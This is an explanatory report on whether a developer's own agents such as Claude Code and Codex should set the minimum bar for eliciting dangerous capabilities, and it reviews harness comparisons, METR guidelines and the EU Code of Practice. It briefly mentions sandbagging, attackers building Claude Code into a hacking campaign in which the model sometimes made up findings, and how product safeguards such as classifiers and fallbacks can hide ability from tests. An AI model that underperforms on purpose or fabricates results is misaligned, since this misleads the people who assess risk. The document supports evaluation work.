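# Objections to using a developer's own products as the elicitation standard

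## What the standard requires and what it can show

An inability claim is an AI developer's statement that one of its models lacks a dangerous capability, so the model could not do the harm in question even if someone tried to make it. Such claims matter because developers' safety policies often require stronger protections once a model's measured ability reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. A developer that can show its model is below the threshold may release it without those protections. To provide the evidence, testers give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability and report how many it completes.

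Google DeepMind published one of the more explicit examples, an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether "the model" in that argument meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and other software around it.

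A model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. A harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. A product agent is a model in the harness that its developer ships to customers or uses internally, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Testers usually have their own harness, called the evaluation harness.

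Harnesses vary widely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes two of its own, ReAct and Triframe, alongside the products Codex and Claude Code. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model plans, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the best one is carried out. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor, while Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, and each developer has tuned its product to its own models.

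Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a given test and the score it would reach with stronger elicitation, and a weak harness can make that gap wide. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, agents receive the code and data behind published scientific papers and must reproduce the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in its standard harness, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. In December 2025, after a tip from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, the team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code. Corrected grading then raised the Claude Code score to 95%, but the team gave no corrected figure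 for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is between 42% and 78%.

Extra spending does not explain the difference. The weaker run cost about $169 and the stronger one about $87, according to the leaderboard's results pages, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*. Reproducing a paper is harmless, but if the tasks had been dangerous and the threshold 50%, a tester using CORE-Agent would have reported that the model was safely below the threshold when it was well above it in software anyone could buy.

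### The rule and a worked case

The product standard is a proposed guard against this kind of error. On the same model and the same tasks, the score in the evaluation harness must be no lower than the highest score of any agent the developer ships or uses internally. Write S(h) for the score the model reaches in harness h, e for the evaluation harness, and P for the set of harnesses in the developer's shipped and internal agents. The standard is then:

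S(e) ≥ max S(p), taken over every p in P

Since the comparison is between scores, a tester need not run the evaluation in the developer's product, so long as somebody has measured what the product can do. The result also depends on the model. If Claude Code stood in for the best of Anthropic's agents, CORE-Agent would have met the standard on CORE-Bench for one Claude model and missed it for three:

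| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Does CORE-Agent meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | Yes |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | No |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | No |

The leaderboard team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder stronger models. In either case, an assessor cannot assume that a pass with last year's model still holds for this year's.

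The word "highest" also matters because a model can score differently in different products from the same developer. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra model at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. A tester who matched only the ChatGPT score would have reached half of what OpenAI's customers could already get with Codex.

Suppose a developer's policy sets the capability threshold at 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 30 in the evaluation harness, and the developer claims that it lacks the capability. On the same tasks, the model solves 44 in the developer's shipped coding agent and 58 in an agent that the developer's researchers use. The evaluation fails the standard because the model solved fewer tasks in the harness than in the researchers' agent. The developer's claim is also false under its own policy, since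 58 is above the threshold of 50.

Without the internal agent, no known score crosses the threshold, but the evaluation still fails the standard, 30 against 44. The developer can no longer use the 30 as evidence of the model's limits, because a tool it already owned scored 14 points higher, and nobody has given a reason to think 44 is the maximum. Failing the standard undermines the developer's claim but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

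Suppose the developer then improves its evaluation harness until the model solves 46, which meets the standard. A skilled outside team might still reach 55, and comparing 46 with 44 would not reveal that. The standard sets only a minimum level of elicitation, so meeting it does not show that nobody could draw out more.

Meeting the product standard supports an even narrower conclusion. Barrett and colleagues judged the tests behind DeepMind's claim on three questions: whether the tasks represent the capability, whether the model really does poorly on them, and whether poor results carry over to deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The product standard addresses almost only the second question, so a developer could match the elicitation used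 in all its products and still learn very little if the tasks were badly chosen.

Assessors need to fix a margin of error in advance, or they will pass and fail harnesses on noise when scores are nearly tied. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same 80 coding tasks in the vendors' own harnesses and in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. The neutral harness fails a literal reading of the standard, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.4 points in its favour to 6.9 points against it.

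Averages can mislead in the other direction. With Claude Opus 4.8, Arjmandi's neutral harness was slightly ahead overall, but it led by 9.0 points on repository tasks and trailed by 23.7 points on contest problems. Arjmandi made that split after seeing the data and asks for a designed replication, so the result is only suggestive. It is still a reason to compare scores on tasks relevant to the danger rather than on a general mixture.

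"The same tasks" should also mean the same budget. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, but the number of tokens (units of text) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Under a tight token cap, a harness that uses more tokens could fail tasks it would otherwise have finished.

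### Why anyone would use products as the yardstick

The main argument for the standard is that a product's score shows the model can perform at least that well, so nobody has to speculate about whether better elicitation could reach that level. Developers also have commercial reasons to make their agents good, and they put real engineering into them. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that earlier work on a coding harness and a design aid raised Claude's performance well above its baseline. The leaderboard team adds that a developer can train its model to suit its own harness, which outsiders can't do. Where the product is on sale, people who misuse the model can also start from it.

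Critics have made this argument about METR's own work. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR takes most of these measurements in ReAct and Triframe, and it acknowledges that people doubt the results because so much work has gone into Claude Code and Codex. In April 2026, critics wrote that METR did not test models inside either product, that it relied on a proprietary harness called Inspect, and that its chart had therefore understated the best systems since the products appeared in 2025.

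The critics were right to ask for the product standard, though they had some of the facts wrong. Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, as METR (2026) had explained when it moved its tests there, and it can host many harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. METR had also already compared those two products with its own harnesses and found no significant gain from using them. The critics corrected their text when they learned of this. But outsiders could not know whether METR's harnesses kept up with the products until METR ran that comparison, and the product standard would make it routine.

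No regulator, standards body or evaluation organisation appears to have adopted the rule in this exact form. Some commentators have proposed a similar rule, under which a developer that keeps its harness secret would also run the same model in the strongest open-source harness and publish both scores. The closest texts from organisations are guidelines that METR wrote in 2024 and an appendix to the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

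### METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines

In its guidelines for testing general autonomous abilities, METR set a higher aim than the product standard does. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. That improvement might come from people who steal the model or from the developer's own staff modifying it, and users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches. METR also worried that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

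The procedure starts with basic elicitation, in which evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, then give it the best available harness and tools. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. METR offered some baseline agents but expected the large developers to have significantly better ones. Where several versions of the model or harness exist, evaluators should use the one that performs best. They can either run several or explain why the one they chose should perform best.

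That instruction is the closest precedent for the product standard. On a natural reading, a developer whose coding product outperforms its evaluation harness on the same tasks has not evaluated its highest-performing version.

Evaluators then read through the remaining failures and sort them into three kinds. A *spurious* failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that works across almost all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators must deal with every spurious failure, even in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the run at the point of failure, or count the run as a success.

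A *real* failure is one with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators make a good-faith effort to reduce these failures on a separate set of practice tasks, then accept any that remain in the final test.

A *tradeoff* is a failure that is easy to fix for one task, but the fix may make the agent worse at others. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators may treat such a failure as spurious and fix it immediately. Otherwise they try to fix it using the practice tasks, addressing at least the five most important types of failure, and count the failures that remain as real.

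METR listed, as one cause of spurious failure, that a model may have the disposition that suits the developer's main product rather than the one that suits the evaluation. Habits that help a paying customer can lower a test score, so the oldest source for the standard already contains a warning about it.

At the end of an evaluation under METR's scheme, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggested that another team should ideally try to improve it. The product standard replaces part of that declaration with a number, which makes it easier to check but less ambitious. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under its scheme, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

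### Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice

The nearest official rule comes from the European Union. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's duties are binding, and the EU's AI Office gained power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

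Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before placing one of the most advanced general-purpose models on the market. Lighter checks along the way are exempt. Signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. These techniques include more computing time, better harnesses and tools, further training and prompt engineering.

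At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario and "match the expected use context" of the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To determine that context, they look at systems where integration of the model is planned or under consideration. They also look at systems that currently use similar models, if they know of these systems and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model.

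The Code's duty to match expected use is close to the product standard. A developer that plans to put a model into its coding agent must test it with equivalent software. The Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", which suggests that the duty also covers internal agents and products built by other companies. The Code therefore covers more than the product standard, but it is also looser, because it requires an equivalent set-up and does not require a comparison of scores. A tester could supply the same kinds of tools as the product, score well below it, and still argue that the context matched.

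The phrase "state of the art" might close that gap, but Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) note in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide what qualifies. They argue that developers' practice alone should not determine this, and propose that a measure should be available, proportionate to its burden and open to independent checking. A shipped agent is plainly available and outsiders can test it, but an internal agent is harder for them to check. Requiring developers to match a long list of agents may be disproportionate.

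GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also concludes that providers keep considerable discretion under the Code over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare. METR's (2025) example of a developer safety framework, based partly on the Code, repeats the call for state-of-the-art elicitation and adds safety margins.

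Public reporting on elicitation was limited when the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' disclosures with Appendix 3.2 in November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation methods, though OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which of several techniques each evaluation used. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute entered "Not Mentioned". An outsider cannot apply the product standard to a company that does not disclose its harness.

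### Five objections

The standard faces five objections. Developers build their agents for ordinary work, often with a person looking on, so the best coding product may be poor at eliciting a dangerous skill. Products carry safeguards that refuse or divert harmful requests, which can push their scores far below what the model can do. Large developers have many agents and change them often, so matching all of them could take money and staff time away from better tests. A determined attacker may build something much stronger than any product, so passing would give little assurance. And because the developer's own agents set the standard, a developer with weaker products faces an easier test.

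## Whether agents built for ordinary work suit dangerous tasks

Most users of Claude Code or Codex want software written or repaired, and they are usually available while the agent works. The agent can ask which of two designs they prefer, wait for permission before running a risky command, or return a partial result and offer to continue. Both products' prompts include an instruction to keep a to-do list on long jobs. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep runs short, because customers dislike waiting and every extra step costs money.

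Tests for dangerous capabilities usually give an agent a task and a large budget, leave it to work alone, and score what it has produced by the end. An agent that stops to ask a question may end its run, because nobody is there to answer. The task may also need tools that a coding product lacks, such as network scanners or laboratory software. A developer's best coding agent may therefore be a poor choice for eliciting dangerous capabilities.

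How much a bad fit matters depends on how the assessor uses the product. If testers run the dangerous tasks inside the coding agent and report the result, a bad fit lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it is. If the product is the standard an evaluation harness has to match, a bad fit makes the standard easy to meet, and the assessor learns very little when a harness meets it. A harness that scores below the product still fails, however bad the fit, because the model has already reached the higher score.

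Researchers have measured how well products do against other harnesses, mostly on coding tasks.

### METR's test of Codex and Claude Code

In February 2026 METR measured time horizons for GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, adding to those it already had for GPT-5 in Triframe and Opus 4.5 in ReAct. Preliminary measurements had suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 in ReAct, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its own two harnesses for that model. METR adapted both products slightly for unattended work by adding automatic retries for model requests that timed out and messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in either harness, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

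METR then looked for tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own harness, and read those transcripts for technical faults. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of a stray space or line break, and METR rescored those runs. Any bias from this check would have helped the products, since METR was looking for faults that had lowered their scores.

Neither product came out clearly ahead. To gauge the uncertainty, METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

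The transcripts showed some of the habits that the objection predicts. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report to a user who did not exist, offering, for example, to save its changes to the project's version history. The METR researcher thought the model had failed to recognise that the test was fully automated, and that the lack of dialogue might have confused it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. The researcher suspected that the model was reluctant to return to items it had ticked off its list.

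Another failure looks more like carelessness. One task limited how many times the agent could query a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that never printed the results. METR did not report how often any of these failures occurred in its own harnesses, so the transcripts cannot show how much these failures put the products at a disadvantage.

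Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also acknowledged that its software for running the two products was rough, and that a few changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve their results.

The choice of model was a larger limitation. METR used the ordinary GPT-5, although GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex. The researcher doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling could put a model past a capability threshold. METR's earlier trials reduce this worry somewhat, because it saw no major improvements over its own harnesses when it tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.

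METR was not surprised by the result because people often check in on a product's work, while METR's agents get no human input. This explanation is close to the objection. Even so, two lightly modified products roughly matched harnesses that METR had built for unattended tasks. The habits in the transcripts are real, but they did not make either product a clearly bad measurement tool in this test.

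### Coding comparisons with tighter controls

Arjmandi compared vendors' harnesses with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many companies. Arjmandi gave each run its own virtual machine and switched off the vendors' approval and sandboxing layers so that the agents never had to wait for permission.

Arjmandi first ran 256 private tasks once in each vendor's harness. The final set of 80 included all 24 tasks that only one vendor's agent had solved, 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Each agent then attempted every task in this set twice. Selecting tasks this way makes the set sensitive to differences between the agents but unrepresentative of coding work in general.

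With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness solved 48.8% and deepagents 50.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10.0 points behind to 7.5 points ahead for Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.5 was almost level as well. The scores behind the split by task type, with repairs to existing code bases on one side and problems from programming contests on the other, were:

| Model | Task type | Vendor's harness | Neutral harness |
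|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest problems | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic's harness did best on the contest problems and lost ground on the repository tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if commercial tuning mainly helped with the work that customers pay for. The lead on contest problems could be anywhere from 2.6 to 44.7 points, and the split was made after the fact, so the result is too weak to build a theory on. It does suggest that an assessor cannot predict a product's strengths from what the developer sells it for.

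Arjmandi's timings fit the idea that products finish early. With Opus 4.8, deepagents, the neutral harness, reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness reached it in one. Deepagents also made about twice as many tool calls per session, a median of 90.5 against 44.5. It had already produced a correct solution in 11 of its 32 interrupted runs, and a longer limit might have raised its total further. Arjmandi did not test whether finishing sooner made Anthropic's harness fail any tasks. In a dangerous-capability test that allows hours or days, stopping early could matter much more than it did here.

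Repeated runs of a single agent also differ, and most comparisons of harnesses don't measure by how much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns as their control. They ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. All seven models attempted its 45 hardest tasks, most rated at one to four hours of human work, and four also attempted a larger set of 447.

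On the hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same model in the same harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Someone who had run each harness only once could easily have attributed a chance difference to the harness.

That nearly happened with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. With both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

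The results for Claude Opus 5.5 bear most directly on the product standard, because Claude Code and the model come from the same developer. Of the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 tasks from the larger set, Claude Code scored 95.1% and the other two scored 93.1% and 93.4%. Liu and Han estimate that lead at between zero and four points, and it was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. An assessor who allowed a sensible margin of error would pass either open-source harness on the hard tasks, but would find the larger set a close decision.

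Claude Code's distinctive features did not seem to contribute much either. Liu and Han removed its file-editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a release from a year earlier. With each version, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the hard set. Results were similar for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek's own command-line agent and between 19 and 23 with the other three harnesses.

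Harness choice did have a large effect with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Its limit on the length of a single response seems to be the main reason. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. Under METR's guidelines, a cut-off response would count as a spurious failure, and a tester can find such faults by reading transcripts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, and the lead held up in a second run.

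All of these runs were offline. In early trials with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs had fetched the published fix from the internet, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. That was the right choice for measuring coding skill, but their results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which using a network is part of the skill.

### The CORE-Bench exception

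These near-ties are hard to reconcile with CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the evaluators' harness and 78% in Claude Code. Faulty grading does not explain that gap. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes grading faults that included penalties for tiny rounding differences and instructions vague enough to allow several valid readings. The team accepted Claude Code's answers on eight such tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible because its data had gone offline. These corrections raised Claude Code's score from 78% to 95%.

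The harness that scored 42% might have lost points to the same faults. It passed 19 of the benchmark's 45 tasks. Even if it also deserved credit on all eight disputed tasks, it would have reached 27 of the remaining 44, or about 61%, still far below 95%. The team also found that many grading faults appear only with capable agents, which solve tasks in valid ways that the grading did not account for, so the old grading is more likely to have lowered Claude Code's score than the weaker harness's.

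Chance is also a poor explanation, even though the leaderboard's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each Claude entry. Claude Code solved 16 more tasks than the evaluators' harness. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on a different set of tasks of the same size, the number solved changed by at most three. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but 16 is well above three. With Opus 4.1, the evaluators' harness solved four more tasks than Claude Code, a difference that could well be noise.

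The most likely explanation is that the evaluators' harness had fallen behind. The team had built a single harness to work with every model, so that it could compare them fairly, and had created the benchmark when the best agents scored around 20%. METR, by contrast, chose between harnesses for each model, and Liu and Han used current releases of harnesses whose makers update them constantly. The comparison with Claude Code revealed an outdated harness on CORE-Bench, which is what the product standard is meant to do, but it does not show that products beat well-maintained harnesses in general.

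A larger collection of cases supports the objection's premise that a harness's fit to the task matters. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, May 2026) gathered 64 pairs of public results in which the same model ran in two harnesses. The median gap was 16 percentage points. In 36 of the pairs, one harness was specific to the benchmark and the other was general, and the specific one scored higher in 34. On a benchmark of airline customer service, a purpose-built harness beat a general agent by 14 to 38 points across nine models.

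The median probably overstates the effect of a typical change of harness. For some benchmarks Donahue compared the best and worst systems listed for each model, which selects for wide gaps, and most results came from single runs. Donahue also wrote that Claude Code won with every generation of Claude tested, which overlooks Opus 4.1. The pattern of specific harnesses beating general ones is harder to dismiss. A coding agent used for a biology task would be in the same position as the general agent, so the assessor should expect it to underperform until somebody adapts it.

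### Cyber, biology and AI research

None of these comparisons reports a separate result for hacking or for biology. METR's comes closest to doing so for hacking, since its tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the February test combined them into one time horizon for each model and harness. Codex could have trailed on software and led on hacking, much as Opus 4.8's results split in Arjmandi's data, and the overall figure would not show it.

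Coding results are still partly relevant to cyber and AI research tasks, which also require an agent to use a command line, edit files and keep track of a long session. If a product and an evaluation harness score equally on hard coding tasks, neither is likely to have a serious fault in how it handles these functions. CORE-Bench is probably the public comparison closest to AI research, since the agent must install and run other people's research code, some of it from computer science. It also produced the widest gap in a product's favour, so an assessor should not assume that equal scores on software repair will hold for AI research.

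A biology test might ask the model to find faults in a laboratory procedure, search scientific databases or operate design software. Coding results are almost no help in judging whether a harness supports such work. An assessor who has only coding results should record that nobody has yet applied the product standard to the biological tasks. The developer can then run the comparison on those tasks or on harmless ones that use the same tools, or explain why coding results should also apply to biology.

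METR's more recent work raises the same issue for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models on capabilities that could speed up AI development. The February result covered two models from 2025, so it doesn't show whether METR's own harnesses would still perform as well as the products on newer models. Before running the full test, METR picks the harness for each model by trying candidates, including Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of practice tasks. Anyone who cites a METR score as evidence that a model lacks a capability therefore needs to check which harness was used for that model.

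### Attackers who used Claude Code

Supporters of the standard can reply that real attackers have already chosen a product built for ordinary work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

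A capable group chose Claude Code for hacking, which is strong evidence that a coding agent belongs in the comparison for cybersecurity. Any developer whose evaluation harness scores below its coding agent on cyber tasks would be understating a capability that attackers have used.

However, the attackers did not use Claude Code as an ordinary customer would. They built their own framework around it and connected it to standard security tools. A tester who ran the same cyber tasks in unmodified Claude Code would be comparing the evaluation harness with something weaker than the attackers' setup. How much further a specialised harness could go is a separate question, but the case shows that the unmodified product is too weak a standard for cyber tasks.

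People also directed the campaign, choosing the targets and stepping in at a few important decisions. Anthropic noted that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, so somebody had to check them. Stopping to report and wait for instructions is a drawback in an unattended test, but it may suit an attacker who is watching. Where supervised misuse is a realistic threat, the assessor should want some runs in which a person answers the agent's questions and corrects its mistakes. Without such runs, both the product and the evaluation harness may score below what the same model would achieve with an operator.

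The report also describes only one case in one domain. Anthropic could investigate it because the attackers used Anthropic's service, whereas groups that run freely downloadable models on their own computers leave no such record. The report does not show which tools most attackers prefer, and it has no bearing on whether a coding agent would help someone misuse biology.

### Deciding whether a product is a relevant comparison

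The assessor can begin by writing down how long the agent must work on the dangerous task, whether anyone will be there to help, and which tools it needs. The developer then adapts its product to match, using changes that a determined customer could also make. For most coding agents, that means switching off requests for permission, stating in the prompt that no user will reply, showing the agent its remaining budget and connecting the missing tools. Spending limits may also need to be raised so that they don't end runs early. In a rehearsal, Arjmandi found that a cap of $4 per run was cutting off Anthropic's harness on tasks from one of the code bases, and raised it to $8 before the main test.

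A small pilot on practice tasks from the same domain will show whether the preparation worked. A few dozen tasks are not enough to rank two harnesses that score within several points of each other, so the pilot's purpose is to read the failures.

| What the product's failed runs contain | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|
| A question, a request for permission or a report to an absent user | Correct the prompt or settings and rerun the tasks |
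| A response or run that hit a limit on length, time or spending | Raise the limit, or have the harness continue the response |
| Attempts to use a tool the product does not have | Add the tool; if that is impossible, find another comparison for these tasks |
| Early submission with plenty of budget left | Tell the agent to check its work and keep trying, then rerun |
| Mistakes about the subject itself, in the product and the evaluation harness alike | Accept the product as a relevant comparison |

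Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 network-intrusion tasks. The evaluation harness solves 12 and the company's coding agent, as shipped, solves 5, so the evaluation meets the product standard. The assessor reads the agent's 35 failures and finds that it stopped to ask for permission in 14 and lacked a network tool in another 9. The developer changes the permission settings, adds the tool and repeats the test, and the agent solves 21. The evaluation harness now falls 9 tasks short of the standard, and the developer has to improve it before using its score to support an inability claim.

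## How product safeguards lower the measured score

Even with the right tools and settings, an agent can score far below its model's ability if the developer has built it not to help with the task. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and routing rules that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. Dangerous-capability tests are full of such requests, or of harmless ones that resemble them, so safeguards affect these tests far more often than they affect ordinary work.

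Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of trained weights as two products. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, had some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that they flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The average rate for customers is therefore a very poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger in a hacking test.

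### Refusals, blocks, fallbacks and hidden limits

A model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline harmful requests. That training is part of the weights, so it remains when the developer switches off the filters around the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor for vetted partners, still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Refusals are usually easy to find in a transcript, and METR's guidelines treat them as spurious failures.

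A filter can also end a run that the model would have continued. Fable 5's cyber filter begins with a probe that reads the model's internal activity in all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Blocking is the default in the API, which returns a blocked request as a successful call with "refusal" as the stop reason (AESOP Academy, 2026). A testing script that looks only for errors would therefore miss the block and could record the run as an ordinary failure.

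Fallbacks to another model are harder to notice because the run continues and produces an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice tells the user which model replied. Programmers can choose automatic fallback, and the response then records it. In some other Claude interfaces, users cannot turn fallback off, and the switch appears as an event in the session log. A tester who saves only the final answers may end up with a score that combines the answers of two models.

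A loss in score is hardest to detect when an agent keeps working but does less than it could. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind for work on building frontier language models. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarised the original system card, Anthropic limited the model on those tasks by changing its prompt, steering its internal activity or applying light extra training. Users got no fallback model and no notice. The safeguard was estimated to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of AI-development skills could consist almost entirely of affected tasks. A low score on such a test would have come with no refusal, block or change of model to explain it. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

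### How far Fable 5's safeguards lowered its scores

Anthropic ran cyber evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests and used no fallback, and the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress. Anthropic says Fable 5 with fallback on performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so Anthropic left Fable 5 out and published results for Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The Opus 4.8 column below is therefore a good estimate of what a tester would have measured in Fable 5 with fallback.

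| Cyber test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: trials producing a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of capability milestones reached | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The fallback would hide almost 80 points of ability on Firefox and less than 6 on CyberGym. The loss depends on how far the fallback model scores below the main one on each test, so an assessor cannot measure it on one test and apply the same correction to another.

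Safeguards also lower scores on harmless tests. Digital Applied (2026) reported from the system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, triggered a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. The score fell only slightly because Opus 4.8 is good at these tasks. But anyone comparing two harnesses on coding tasks should still check that the safeguards acted equally often in both, since the effect of extra refusals could be mistaken for a weaker harness.

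### A worked correction

Suppose a model solves 60% of 100 tasks without safeguards, and safeguards then act on 30 of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. The model still solves 60% of the other 70, or 42 tasks. If the 30 affected tasks count as failures, its score is 42%. If a fallback model takes over those 30 and solves 20% of them, it adds 6 tasks, and the score is 48%.

In general, let p be the share of tasks the model solves without interference, b the share on which safeguards act, and q the share of those that the fallback model solves. The measured score is then:

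p(1 − b) + qb

With the figures above, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48, or 48%. If the developer's capability threshold were 50%, scores of 42% and 48% would both put the model below it, although its real score is 60%.

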